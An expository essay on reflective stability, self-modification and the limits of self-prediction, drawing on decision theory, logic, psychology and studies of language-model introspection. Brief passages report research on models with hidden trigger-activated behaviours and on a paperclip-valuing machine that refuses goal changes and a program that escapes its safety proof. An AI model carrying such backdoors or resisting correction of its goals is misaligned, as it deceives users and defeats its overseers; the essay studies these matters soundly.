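# Reflective stability and planned self-change with incomplete self-knowledge

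## What does it mean for an agent to be reflectively stable?

Reflective stability is a concept from decision theory and the theory of artificial intelligence that concerns agents able to change themselves or build other agents to act in their place. *Reflective stability*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls an agent reflectively stable "in some regard" if, given a choice of how to construct a successor or rewrite its own code, it will construct only a successor that thinks similarly in that regard. Yudkowsky had computer programs in mind, but the definition fits anything that helps determine what it later becomes, including people. People change themselves slowly, with poor control and incomplete knowledge of how they work. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and logicians have mostly worked separately on whether such an agent can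 still plan its own changes.

*Why Reflective Stability is Important*, a forum post, gives a practical motive for the concept. It describes a hypothetical designer who proves that a program's internal search can never turn up a malicious sub-program. The proof assumes that the search loop runs exactly 100 times. If more runs would give better results, the program has a reason to raise the number, and the proof no longer applies once it does.

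### The terms, in one everyday case

Suppose Ruth wants to become someone who exercises. She is an agent because she takes in information and acts in ways that tend to push the world in some direction. At present, she stays in bed when her alarm rings at six and it is raining. This is a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way in a certain situation. Her policy is the full list of what she would do in each situation she could face.

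*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), a paper on when agents keep their properties over time, represents a policy as a function π: O → A. The function assigns to each observation o in the set O one of the actions available at that observation. Each entry is an observation-action pair, such as (rain at six, turn over).

Ruth's utility function represents her preferences by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes she prefers. Suppose it gives 10 to a year that leaves her fit and 6 to a year that leaves her well rested but short of breath on the stairs. These numbers need not exist anywhere in her head. She wants to change her present policy because it leads to the second kind of year.

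A self-modification is any act by which an agent changes its own later policy or values, whether immediately or gradually. The agent that acts afterwards is its successor. A program's successor may be a new system. When Ruth modifies herself in January, her successor is Ruth in March. Demski and colleagues distinguish the "agent-moment", which makes one decision at one time, from the "agent-over-time", a collection of such moments grouped under one identity. Ruth in January and Ruth in March are two agent-moments, and the first can influence what the second does.

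Finally, Ruth has a self-model, which is what she believes about how she works and how she will act. She thinks she is lazy, when perhaps she just goes to bed too late. A self-model that leaves out such things or gets them wrong is partial, and her plans based on it may fail for reasons she cannot see.

### Approving one's own kind, and approving nothing else

Yudkowsky distinguishes reflective stability from a weaker condition, reflective consistency. An agent is reflectively consistent if it approves of building a successor that makes decisions the same way it does. It is reflectively stable if it approves only of such successors.

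His example is the satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough, where a maximiser takes the best plan available. "Good" here means expected utility: the utilities of the possible outcomes, averaged with their probabilities as weights. Let a satisficer accept any plan worth at least 10, and let it choose a successor. One candidate is another satisficer, and building it would be worth 12. The satisficer approves, since 12 clears the bar, so its way of deciding is reflectively consistent. Another candidate is a maximiser, worth 15. The satisficer approves of that one too, for exactly the same reason, and the maximiser does not decide as the satisficer does. The satisficer is therefore consistent and unstable. A maximiser with the same two candidates before it would accept only the 15. (Causal decision theory, a standard rule that judges an act by what it causes, fails even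 the weaker test, since in some problems it recommends replacing itself with another rule.)

The satisficer is unstable because it would accept the maximiser as a choice. The example doesn't show that it will choose the maximiser, and a satisficer that never has that option may stay as it is indefinitely. Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues for a stronger claim. A maximiser always takes the act with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes takes another, so a maximiser's existence yields at least as much expected utility as that of an otherwise equal satisficer. Armstrong allows an exception where other agents penalise maximisers for being maximisers. If the satisficer's strategy is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, becoming a maximiser is the easier way to reach its target.

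This does not yet show that satisficers want to become maximisers. As readers of the post objected, a satisficer that already expects to reach its target has no reason to change. One of them, BruceyB, gave an example of a satisficer that does have a reason. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, he offers her 10. Sally knows she would accept the 9 because it meets her target, so her expectation as a satisficer is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is too low. As a maximiser she would hold out for the 10, and her expectation would be ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Before the toss, she can therefore meet her target in expectation only by rewriting herself as a maximiser.

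Sally's wish to change depends on an accurate forecast of her own behaviour, because a mistake in her self-model can hide a flaw in her policy. If she had wrongly believed that she would refuse the first prize, she would have calculated an expectation of 9, found nothing to fix, and gone on stage unchanged. She would have taken the 9 paperclips when the host offered them.

Other readers of Armstrong's post objected to its definition of a satisficer. Armstrong's satisficer cares whether the expected number of paperclips reaches 9. It would be content with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, since the expected number is 10. A different agent might value each paperclip up to the ninth and none beyond it. That agent would refuse the gamble, and in Sally's place it would see no gain from a rewrite, because a tenth paperclip is worth nothing to it and its expectation stays at 8.5 either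 way. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximiser of a capped utility function. In the end, both sides agreed on how each kind of agent behaves but disagreed about the word "satisficer". Whether "satisficing" is stable therefore depends on which property the word names.

*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, a forum post that has not been peer reviewed, gives a more formal treatment. In its model, the leader of an organisation is about to retire and must choose a successor from a list. Chance then selects a scenario, which is a list of gambles, and the successor chooses among them. Sometimes the candidates include a double of the leader, someone whose choices would give each outcome the same probability as the leader's own choices would in every scenario. The leader is reflectively stable if, whenever a double is available, the leader's choice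 of successor gives each outcome the same overall probability as choosing the double would.

The post calls an agent "consequentialist" if its choice depends only on the ordered list of gambles in front of it, and claims to prove that the stable agents of this kind are exactly the expected utility maximisers, with a fixed series of further rankings to break ties. The core of the proof is a pair of succession problems that can be constructed for any leader whose choices do not all point in one consistent direction. Both problems present the same list of gambles, but the leader's double is in first place in one and in second place in the other. A leader who looks only at the list must respond to both problems in the same way, so in at least one of them its choice differs from what the double would bring about. No such pair can be constructed for an expected utility maximiser.

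The result holds only under strict conditions. The leader must match its double in everything it does, whereas Yudkowsky requires similarity in only one respect. The leader is also told exactly what gamble each candidate amounts to. The post concedes that people rarely choose successors this way and that real thinkers must work out the gambles for themselves. Ruth, for example, isn't told what kind of person each possible January would make her.

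### Stable in what respect?

*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) defines a property of a system as reflectively stable if the system preserves it when it has the choice to modify itself. Because the definition applies to individual properties, it explains how Ruth can seem both settled in her aims and eager to be different. Her concern for her health is stable, since she would refuse a treatment that removed it. That same concern makes her want to lose her disposition to turn over when it rains, so the disposition is unstable.

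The two terms do not always mark the same distinction. Demski's project description, *seeking collaborators*, uses "reflective consistency" as another name for the whole "tiling agents" problem, the study of when an agent's properties persist even though it has opportunities to change them.

A property can be reflectively stable whether it is good or bad. The Arbital article *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* gives the example of offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. If Gandhi knows what the pill does, he refuses it because he foresees that he would go on to murder, which is bad by his present values. The same reasoning applies to a machine that wants only paperclips. It refuses to change what it wants because it foresees that a version of itself with other wants would make fewer paperclips. Similarly, a miser who won't risk learning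 to be generous has a stable attitude to money.

*Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (Yudkowsky, 2016) argues that designers cannot rely on a machine to correct all its flaws as it improves. An ignorant but improving machine will probably learn general relativity without special help, because its ignorance hinders whatever it is trying to do. A machine that wants paperclips instead of human flourishing has no reason to change that goal, because the goal does not hinder it from making paperclips. Yudkowsky extends the point to some decision theories and to priors, the probabilities an agent starts from before it sees evidence. An agent with any of several such theories or priors would endorse the one it has, so learning will not correct a bad one.

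Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, agreed in a comment that such settings do not correct themselves, but thought it more promising to build a system that defers to human judgement about them. The system could then give up its provisional settings when people, on reflection, endorsed others, so only its deference would have to last.

The discussion so far concerns what an agent would want, and Gandhi knows what the pill would do to him. Arbital distinguishes wanting stable preferences from having them. Wanting them requires only that the agent pursue consequences and understand in broad terms how its own makeup affects them, while having them requires the skill to modify itself safely or enough caution not to try. An agent that can't tell which changes lead to which results may want to keep its values and still lose them.

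### Three ways to change oneself

The pill is a direct edit, a single act that changes some part of the agent's policy or values from then on. Demski and colleagues model self-modification this way. A self-modifying action in their model forces certain entries into the policy, and they acknowledge that it is then "absolutely sure to work". Programs can come close to this by rewriting their own code, but Ruth cannot directly set her response to rain at six to "run".

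She can make a commitment, which is an arrangement made now that removes or penalises an option later. Suppose she gives a friend 50 euros to keep if she misses a morning run. She dislikes the rain as much as before, but staying in bed now costs her 50 euros. She will run if she would pay only 30 euros to avoid a wet run, but if she would pay 80, she will stay in bed and lose the money. To set the sum, she needs a fair idea of how much her later self will mind the rain. She may also stop running once the arrangement ends.

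Or Ruth can try to build a habit by running repeatedly. A habit is a disposition that forms when someone repeats an action in a stable setting, and that the setting then triggers without fresh deliberation. If she runs at the same hour, with the same shoes by the same door, each run is exercise today and may also slightly change what she will do tomorrow. But she has to do the early runs without the help of the habit, and although she can decide to run this morning, she can't decide that running will become automatic.

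The notation of Demski and colleagues is poorly suited to gradual change because it counts everything an agent remembers as part of what it observes. Ruth's memories of forty mornings of running would then put her in a new situation without changing her policy. It is more useful here to let "situation" mean what the world presents, such as the alarm and the rain, and to count the lasting effects of those mornings as a change in Ruth.

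### What a complete view of oneself would contain

An agent with a fully transparent view of itself would know how it would act in every situation, as if its whole policy were written out in a table. If it also knew how each available change would alter the table, it could plan its own alteration by comparing what the resulting tables lead to and choosing the best. Gandhi's knowledge of the pill is a small part of such a view, and the retiring leader is given the results of the comparison without having to make it.

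Even writing out the table is demanding. Demski and colleagues note that writing out a policy in full makes sense only if the number of possible observations is finite. That number can still be very large. For example, twenty yes-or-no facts about a morning, such as whether there was rain, a bad night or a sore knee, give 1,048,576 different mornings.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game from outside it. He can hold the whole game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself because nothing in the game can change him. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. She is also made of the same sort of parts as everything around her, so she can change. She can try to improve herself, but she has no guarantee that a given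 change will help or preserve her original goals.

Ruth is in Emmy's position. She knows a few rows of her table well, including what she will do if it is raining at six. She is guessing about frost. She has no idea what she will do if she catches a cold after three weeks of running, and that may decide whether the whole project succeeds. She can still put her shoes by the door tonight. What can an agent plan about its own later conduct when it can read only part of its table?

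## How far can an agent know and predict itself?

Ruth could fill in more rows of her table by paying attention. A month of notes on what she does when the alarm rings would give her an entry for frost. She couldn't fill other gaps however carefully she looked, because some facts about an agent's later acts depend on what the agent concludes about them. Logicians have worked out limits of this kind that hold even for ideal agents with unlimited time. Psychologists have studied the separate question of how well ordinary people know themselves, and their findings are mostly more discouraging.

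### Predictions that defeat themselves

*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. When someone feeds the box a prediction of which light it will flash, it flashes the other one. A beginner could write the program. No prediction fed into the box can come true while the box works properly, even in a world whose laws fix every event in advance.

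The same construction works inside a single agent. Suppose Ruth has a faculty that infallibly predicts her own actions. Whenever she wonders what she will do at six, it returns "run" or "stay in bed", always correctly and in time. Suppose also that she resolves to do the opposite of whatever it returns. If it returns "run", she stays in bed, and if it returns "stay in bed", she runs. Either prediction is false, so the faculty cannot be infallible. Logicians call this a diagonal argument. In general, one lists all agents down the side of a table and all questions along the top, then defines a contrary agent by reversing every entry on the diagonal.

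The contradiction arises only if the agent learns of the prediction before acting and is inclined to defy it. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) points out that Alice can still predict Bob if she seals her forecast in an envelope and lets him open it afterwards. She needs only a little more computing power than he has. In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) describes studying the menu at the same Santa Fe restaurant for years and feeling until the last moment that he might order anything. He ordered the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife always knew he would.

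In the 1960s the philosopher Michael Scriven argued for the stronger conclusion that some possible person would be unpredictable in principle, even to someone who kept the forecast secret. This "avoider" knows everything the predictor knows, repeats the predictor's calculation, and does the opposite of the result. The predictor can foresee this and reverse the forecast, but that doesn't help, because the avoider defies whatever the final forecast is.

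Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that Scriven had tacitly assumed that both the predictor and the avoider can finish calculating. The predictor has to allow for the avoider's calculation, and the avoider has to repeat the predictor's, so each one's task grows with the other's capacity. There may be no pair of capacities at which both finish. If only the predictor finishes, the avoider never learns the forecast and the forecast stands. If the predictor does not finish, its failure shows only that this predictor needed more time. Scriven needed a single avoider who escapes every predictor, but he showed at most that each predictor may have some avoider who escapes it.

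Ismael explains why a deterministic world does not guarantee a perfect predictor. The laws fix tomorrow only given the total state of the world. A creature inside the world can collect facts forever without learning that it has them all, and one further fact could change the outcome. Ruth may have a perfect record of her own mornings, but tomorrow's run may depend on a virus she has not yet caught from someone else.

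### Having the code and knowing what it does

A program might seem better placed than Ruth, because it can read its own instructions. Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees that anything computable from a program's text can be computed by some program from its own text. A program can't contain a full quotation of itself, because that quotation would have to contain another, and so on. Instead, it can quote one part of itself and include instructions for rebuilding the rest, a technique programmers call quining. An English version is the order: Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who obeys it reproduces the whole order.

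Reading a program's text is not always enough to work out what it will do. Rice's theorem, another result from the theory of computation, concerns questions about what programs compute, such as whether a program ever outputs the word "run". Unless the answer is the same for all programs, no general procedure can work it out correctly from every program's text. Suppose a procedure could answer the question about "run". Take any program Q that does not output the word, and write a new program that first carries out Q and then outputs "run". The new program outputs "run" exactly if Q eventually finishes. The procedure could therefore be used to tell whether any such Q finishes, but Alan Turing had proved that no procedure can settle this in general. His proof that this "halting problem" is unsolvable is also a diagonal argument.

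Rice's theorem rules out a procedure for predicting the behavior of all programs, but many particular programs are easy to predict. A thermostat has two internal states, and anyone who understands it knows what it will do, though Lloyd notes that the thermostat is too simple to know this itself. Software engineers can write a program in a way that lets them prove how it will behave. An agent with some control over its own design could make itself more predictable in the same way, but it would lose some flexibility.

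An agent can't predict its decision by running an exact copy of itself, because the copy would start by running another copy, and so on, and none would ever reach the decision. Two agents that try to simulate each other get stuck in the same way. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) cites the scene in *The Princess Bride* in which Vizzini tries to deduce which of two cups Westley has poisoned by reasoning about what Westley thinks Vizzini thinks. An agent can end the regress by simulating a cruder version of itself that decides without simulating anything, but the result is a forecast of the cruder version, not of the agent itself.

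Lloyd considers deciders whose silence after a time T counts as "no", so every decision has a computable answer. He shows that no general method of prediction can always produce that answer within T. If one could, someone could use it to build a contrary decider that, given the number k, predicts how decider number k responds to question k and returns the opposite, still within T. But the contrary decider also has a number, and given that number it would have to return the opposite of what it returns, which is a contradiction. Lloyd concludes that it is less efficient for a decider to simulate itself than to make the decision directly.

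That slogan is stronger than what the proof establishes. The proof shows that any method that works for every decider is sometimes too slow. It does not rule out a quick rule that works for one person on most mornings. "If it's raining, she stays in bed" takes a second to apply, while Ruth's deliberations may take ten minutes. Lloyd accepts that approximate methods can fail less often as they improve. He adds that no procedure can sort the predictable decisions from the unpredictable ones in advance, so an agent with a good rule about itself may not know which decisions the rule will get wrong.

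### Consistent self-prediction by randomising

The diagonal argument assumes that a prediction must name one act. If a prediction can instead give a probability, a correct prediction can exist even for a contrary agent. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) formalizes this idea.

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that a machine can consult for answers it could not compute. An oracle that solves the halting problem for ordinary programs is no help here, because it cannot in general predict machines that consult the same oracle. A reflective oracle can. A machine submits a query (M, p), which asks whether machine M returns 1 with a probability greater than p. M may itself consult the oracle. Provided M is certain to finish and return 0 or 1, the oracle must obey these rules:

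- If the probability that M returns 1 is above p, the oracle answers 1.
- If that probability is below p, the oracle answers 0.
- If it is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose at random.

A contrary machine queries a reflective oracle about whether the machine will return 1 with probability above ½, then returns the opposite of the answer. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1. The machine returns 1 only when the oracle answers 0, so it returns 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were greater than ½, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, making 1 − q equal to 0, a contradiction. If 1 − q were less than ½, the oracle would have to answer 0 every time, making 1 − q equal to 1, also a contradiction. So 1 − q must be ½, which means the oracle gives each answer half the time and the machine returns 1 half the time. Wyeth and colleagues note that every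 reflective oracle must treat this machine in the same way.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle obeys the rules for all such queries at once. They also show how an agent could use it to decide. Let an agent choose between act 0 and act 1, with utilities u(0) and u(1) on a scale from 0 to 1. It constructs a machine that returns 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2

and asks the oracle whether this probability is above ½. Suppose act 0 brings $20, with utility 0.8, and act 1 brings $15, with utility 0.6. The formula gives (0.6 − 0.8 + 1) / 2 = 0.4. The oracle must answer 0, and the agent takes the $20. At no point does the agent have to simulate its surroundings, which might contain another agent of its own kind. If several such agents meet in a game, each one's behaviour is a best response to the others', which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

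No device can give a reflective oracle's answers exactly and on demand. Wyeth and colleagues show that some reflective oracles are "limit-computable", meaning that a program can approximate them as closely as one likes but cannot report how close it has come. The theory also requires all the agents to share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for separate people and more sensible for a single agent's beliefs about itself.

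They apply the theory to an idealised agent called Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). Its predecessor, AIXI, plans by working out the best act for every later situation. Self-AIXI is uncertain even about its own strategy. It has a model of its environment and a self-model, and it picks the next act with the highest expected reward, assuming its later acts follow the self-model. Ruth plans this way if she decides tonight where to leave her shoes based on what she will probably do at six, regardless of what she would like to do. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that humans arguably plan this way too.

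They prove that the strategy Self-AIXI follows can belong to the class of strategies its self-model covers, so its beliefs about itself need not rule out the truth. It is less certain that Self-AIXI ends up acting as well as AIXI, because the existing argument relies on a technical condition that, according to Wyeth and colleagues, nobody has shown to hold for any combination of strategies and environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the construction to a predictor whose hypotheses include whole universes containing agents that use the same predictor, and proves that such predictors exist. These results show that an agent's self-model can be free of contradiction, but they don't give a limited agent a practical way to arrive at such a model.

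### Forecasting a choice while making it

Some philosophers think a person can't predict a decision while she is still making it. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a decision-maker has no probabilities for the acts she is choosing among. Isaac Levi defended a similar view under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Suppose Ruth is deciding whether to go for a run. According to Spohn and Levi, she can give rain a probability of 70 per cent, but she can't give her run a probability while she is still making up her mind.

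One of their arguments concerns bets. Philosophers often identify a person's probability for an event with the odds at which she would bet on it. Suppose Ruth would rather stay in bed than run in the rain, and it would take 5 euros to make up for the run. Someone offers her a bet that pays 20 euros if she runs. She accepts, runs and collects the money, leaving her 15 euros better off by her own reckoning. She would do this whether she stood to lose 1 euro or 100, because she intends to win. If the bet paid only 2 euros, she would refuse it at any stake. Her decision depends on the size of the prize and her dislike of running in the rain, not on the odds, so the odds can't reveal her probability of running.

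Levi also argued that self-prediction would leave the agent nothing to decide. Suppose Ruth is sure that she will choose rationally, and she sees that running is the rational choice. She must then be certain that she will run, and staying in bed has a probability of zero. Levi held that an act the agent has ruled out is no longer an option for her. Demski and Garrabrant describe a related difficulty for programs that know their own behaviour. A standard way to evaluate an act A is to calculate the probability of each result B given A, which is P(B and A) divided by P(A). If the program is certain that it will not do A, this is 0/0, and the calculation fails. (In what they call the five-and-ten problem, a program that reasons about itself by proof can even end up taking five dollars when it could have had ten.)

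James Joyce replied in *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions* (2002) that the argument from bets depends on a faulty account of how to measure belief. A bet on one's own act changes one's reasons for acting, so it interferes with the belief it is meant to measure. Similarly, a large cold thermometer would cool a thimble of warm water, but the water had a temperature before it was measured. Joyce also thinks a decision involves a self-fulfilling belief about what one will do. Ruth's belief that she will run helps cause her to run, and she needs no prior evidence for that belief.

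In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Wlodek Rabinowicz examined Levi's and Spohn's arguments and also concluded that deliberation need not exclude self-prediction. One argument he considered is that probabilities for one's own options are pointless because they could play no part in choosing among them. Even if this is true, those probabilities may be useful for other choices. Ruth's estimate of how likely she is to run tomorrow may not help her decide whether to run, but it should help her decide whether to arrange to meet a friend in the park.

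Joyce and Rabinowicz seem to have the stronger case in this dispute, at least about bets, but a planner doesn't need to settle it. Levi's problem concerns the options an agent has now. In January, Ruth can't choose what she will do on each morning in March, so she can forecast it without interfering with any choice she is making. The danger is that she will still be forecasting in March, when the choice is hers.

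### Knowing by deciding and knowing by evidence

Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), treats this danger as a clue to what self-knowledge is. Webber (2015), in *Habituation and First-Person Authority*, sets out Moran's account and criticises it. If someone asks Ruth whether she believes it will rain, she looks at the sky. She answers a question about her own mind by considering the weather, and nobody else can find out what she believes in that way. Moran explains this by arguing that it is up to her to decide what she believes. She comes to believe it will rain by judging that it will, so she knows her belief through making that decision and can report it with a special authority.

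An agent can also learn about her own mind from evidence, by noticing what she says and does. Other people can do the same, and may do it better if they have better memories or are less biased in her favor. In Moran's example, the evidence convinces a woman in psychoanalysis that she believes her sibling betrayed her. But when she considers whether the sibling did betray her, she concludes that the sibling didn't, or that she can't tell. She knows of her belief only from evidence, as her analyst does.

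Moran uses "transparency" to mean that we answer a question about what we believe by answering a question about the world. This requires no inward view, so it differs from a fully transparent view of oneself, in which an agent can read its whole policy. Ruth can know whether she believes it will rain by considering whether it will rain, and still have no idea what she will do about her running when she has a cold.

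Moran extends his account to desires. He thinks many desires depend on judgement in a person who is functioning normally. Someone who wants to change jobs and then learns that the alternatives are worse should stop wanting to. Hunger and fatigue do not respond to judgement in this way, and Moran sets them aside as "brute" desires that happen to a person.

Webber argues that this division leaves out habit. Someone might have decided long ago to become an academic philosopher and arranged her money, moves and friendships around that aim. When she discovers that a secure post is many years further off than she thought, she concludes that she should do something else, and leaves. Years later she envies a friend who stayed, though she still believes she was right to leave. Unlike hunger, her desire for the career began in deliberation, and she reasoned from it for years. It has become too settled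 for one contrary judgement to remove. She also seems to know about it without studying her own behaviour, so neither of Moran's two routes accounts for her knowledge.

For evidence, Webber draws on Mischel and Shoda's (1995) theory of personality, which represents the mind as a network of beliefs, desires and feelings whose connections grow stronger each time they are used. He also cites an experiment by Holland and colleagues (2002), who asked people what they thought of Greenpeace and measured how strongly they held that attitude. A week later they gave them a chance to donate and then asked about the attitude again. The first answer predicted donations only among people whose attitude was strong. Among people with weak attitudes, the second answer tended to match whether they had just donated. The experimenters concluded that people construct weak attitudes on the spot from whatever comes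 to mind.

The experiment shows that a sincere report can be a poor guide to later action when the attitude behind it is weak. It doesn't test Webber's main claim, that a strong desire survives a contrary judgement, because it didn't lead anyone to judge against a strong attitude. That claim rests on his examples, which are persuasive because most people have wanted something they had decided against. He is more tentative about belief. In video game experiments, people deciding at high speed shoot black men more often than white men, whether or not the men are armed, and the bias is no weaker in people who reject the stereotype behind it. Webber thinks the association behind this bias is a belief that repetition has hardened. The philosopher Tamar Gendler holds that it isn't a belief, because it doesn't respond to evidence as beliefs should.

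If Webber is right about desire, Ruth can learn less from her resolution than it seems. When she concludes on the first of January that she wants to run, she reports the outcome of that evening's reasoning, which may not yet be a lasting state of hers. Her diary, which records 4 runs on 20 wet mornings, is better evidence of what she is like at six in the morning. But the diary shouldn't settle whether she runs, because a person who only predicted from her record would have no reason to get up on the 21st wet morning.

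### How well people know their own reasons

A diary shows what Ruth did, but she also wants to know why, because her plan depends on what keeps her in bed. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often have no direct access to the causes of what they do.

In their best-known study, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 people to pick the pair of the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and when asked directly whether it could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

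In another study, students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions that seemed unrelated. Some had learned the pair "ocean" and "moon", which made them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across the questions, word pairs of this kind raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent. When asked why they had thought of Tide, students tended to say that it was the best-known brand, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

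Nisbett and Wilson inferred that people explain their own behaviour much as they would explain a stranger's, by thinking of a plausible cause. Their evidence was that people's explanations tended to match the guesses of outsiders who had only read a description of the situation, even when both were wrong. On this account, Ruth calls herself lazy because laziness is the usual explanation for staying in bed. A neighbour would give the same explanation, and both would overlook her bedtime as a possible cause.

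Critics have questioned how much the experiments prove. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) pointed out that participants saw only their own condition. A student who answers "Tide" can't know how often students with other word lists gave that answer, so it is unfair to expect her to report an effect that appears only when someone compares the groups. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) argued that position may not have been the immediate cause in the stocking study. If people examine the pairs from left to right and compare each with the best so far, they may come to favour the last one because of those comparisons. They would then be right to deny that they chose it for its position. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980) argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to at the time, and that errors arise when an experimenter asks for reasons afterwards.

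These criticisms weaken the general claim that people cannot observe their own mental processes. They do less to defend the explanations people give after the event, which are the kind Ruth would use. On Ericsson and Simon's view, she would do better to note her thoughts when the alarm rings than to ask herself at lunchtime why she stayed in bed.

### How well people foresee their own changes

In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson tested whether people can foresee how much they will change. More than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 took part in their studies. In one, over 7,000 people filled in a short questionnaire about their current personality. Half then answered it as they would have ten years earlier, and the other half as they expected to ten years later. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered.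 Studies of values and preferences found the same pattern.

The illusion also seemed to affect how much people would pay. Participants said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite musician perform in ten years. Others said they would pay an average of only $80 to see their favourite musician from ten years ago perform now.

The main comparison is between some people's predictions of how much they will change and other people's memories of how much they have changed. If people exaggerate their past change, the gap could appear even if the predictions were accurate. The researchers therefore checked their personality results against a separate American study that had tested the same adults about ten years apart. The change measured in that study was close to the change their own participants remembered and greater than the change they had predicted.

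That check leaves another difficulty. Suppose a man thinks he is equally likely to become one point more outgoing or one point less. His best single estimate of his future score is his present score, so he appears to predict no change even though he is certain he will change. Some of the apparent illusion may be this kind of uncertainty. The concert prices are harder to explain this way, because someone who expected his tastes to change, in whatever direction, should offer less for a ticket to see his current favourite in ten years' time.

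Ruth risks planning as though her present tastes were permanent. Economists have included this mistake in formal models of choice over time. However, the studies concern change over decades and don't provide an estimate of how much she may change between January and March.

### Self-prediction in language models

Researchers have recently asked large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, similar questions. Experimenters can retrain the models and inspect their internal states, so they can test the models' self-reports in ways that are impossible with people.

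In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder, James Chua and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own responses to hypothetical prompts, such as whether a response would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They then trained a second model to make the same predictions about the first model, using records of its behaviour. Llama 3 70B predicted features of its own responses correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. This suggests that Llama drew on information that was not in the records. The advantage held for simple tasks with short responses and disappeared for more complex ones. These models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems.

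In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley, Xuchan Bao and colleagues tested whether models can describe dispositions acquired in training. They trained GPT-4o on multiple-choice decisions in which the chosen option was always the riskier gamble, but the examples never used words such as "risk". Afterwards the model described itself as bold and risk-seeking. Models trained to write insecure code likewise rated their own code as less secure. Models with hidden behaviours that appeared only in response to a particular trigger could sometimes indicate that they had such a behaviour, but by default they could not state the trigger.

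In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, intervened more directly. He identified the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a concept, added it to a model's processing during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials, even at the most favourable setting. It almost never reported an injected thought when there was none, so guessing is an unlikely explanation.

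Other evidence points against privileged access. Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald (2025) asked models to judge whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the same sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. Self-knowledge in these systems seems to depend heavily on the task, and a model that can describe a broad tendency such as boldness may still fail to predict what it will do in a particular case.

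## When would an agent want dispositions it does not have?

Ruth wants to be someone who runs at six because the runs would do her good. If she could run every morning with the dispositions she has, she would not need to change. Philosophers have paid more attention to stranger cases, in which a disposition benefits an agent although some of the acts it produces do not. In such a case, an agent that always picks the best available act by its own values may still do worse than an agent with the same values and a different disposition.

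In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit studies these cases through what he calls the Self-interest Theory. This theory says that the one supremely rational aim for each person is that her own life go as well as possible for her, and that it is irrational for her to do what she believes will be worse for her. Someone who never does what she believes will be worse for her is "never self-denying". The theory is indirectly self-defeating for a person if trying to achieve the aim it gives her leads her to achieve it less well on the whole.

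Someone who pursues his own interests can end up worse off through simple incompetence. A man who steals whenever he expects to get away with it may often be wrong and go to prison. Parfit sets such cases aside because the fault lies in the man. Parfit is interested in people who never choose the worse of two acts but still lose out because of their dispositions.

### A writer, a robber and a stranded driver

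One of Parfit's examples is Kate, a writer who judges her life by how happy she is. Her strongest desire is to make her books as good as possible, and this desire makes her work rewarding. It also drives her to work until she collapses and becomes depressed for a while. If she worked less hard, her books would be slightly worse and she would be happier.

Suppose the pleasure of Kate's work is worth 100 to her each year, and her collapses reduce that by 20, to 80. If her desire to work were weak enough to let her stop before collapsing, writing would bore her, and the year would be worth only 40. She would like a year worth 100, but no psychologically possible version of her has one, so she can have only 80 or 40.

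Kate should therefore keep her desire. Yet each time she works herself to exhaustion, she does what she believes is worse for her, which is irrational on the Self-interest Theory. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality". He considers the objection that nobody forces Kate to overwork, so she could keep the desire and still go home at six. Kate replies that she would do this only if the desire were weaker. In saying this, she assumes that people's acts always follow from their desires and dispositions. If she could sometimes override her strongest desire by an act of will, she would have to admit that she is irrational, but only in a weak sense, because stopping would be very hard and she would lose too much by making it easier.

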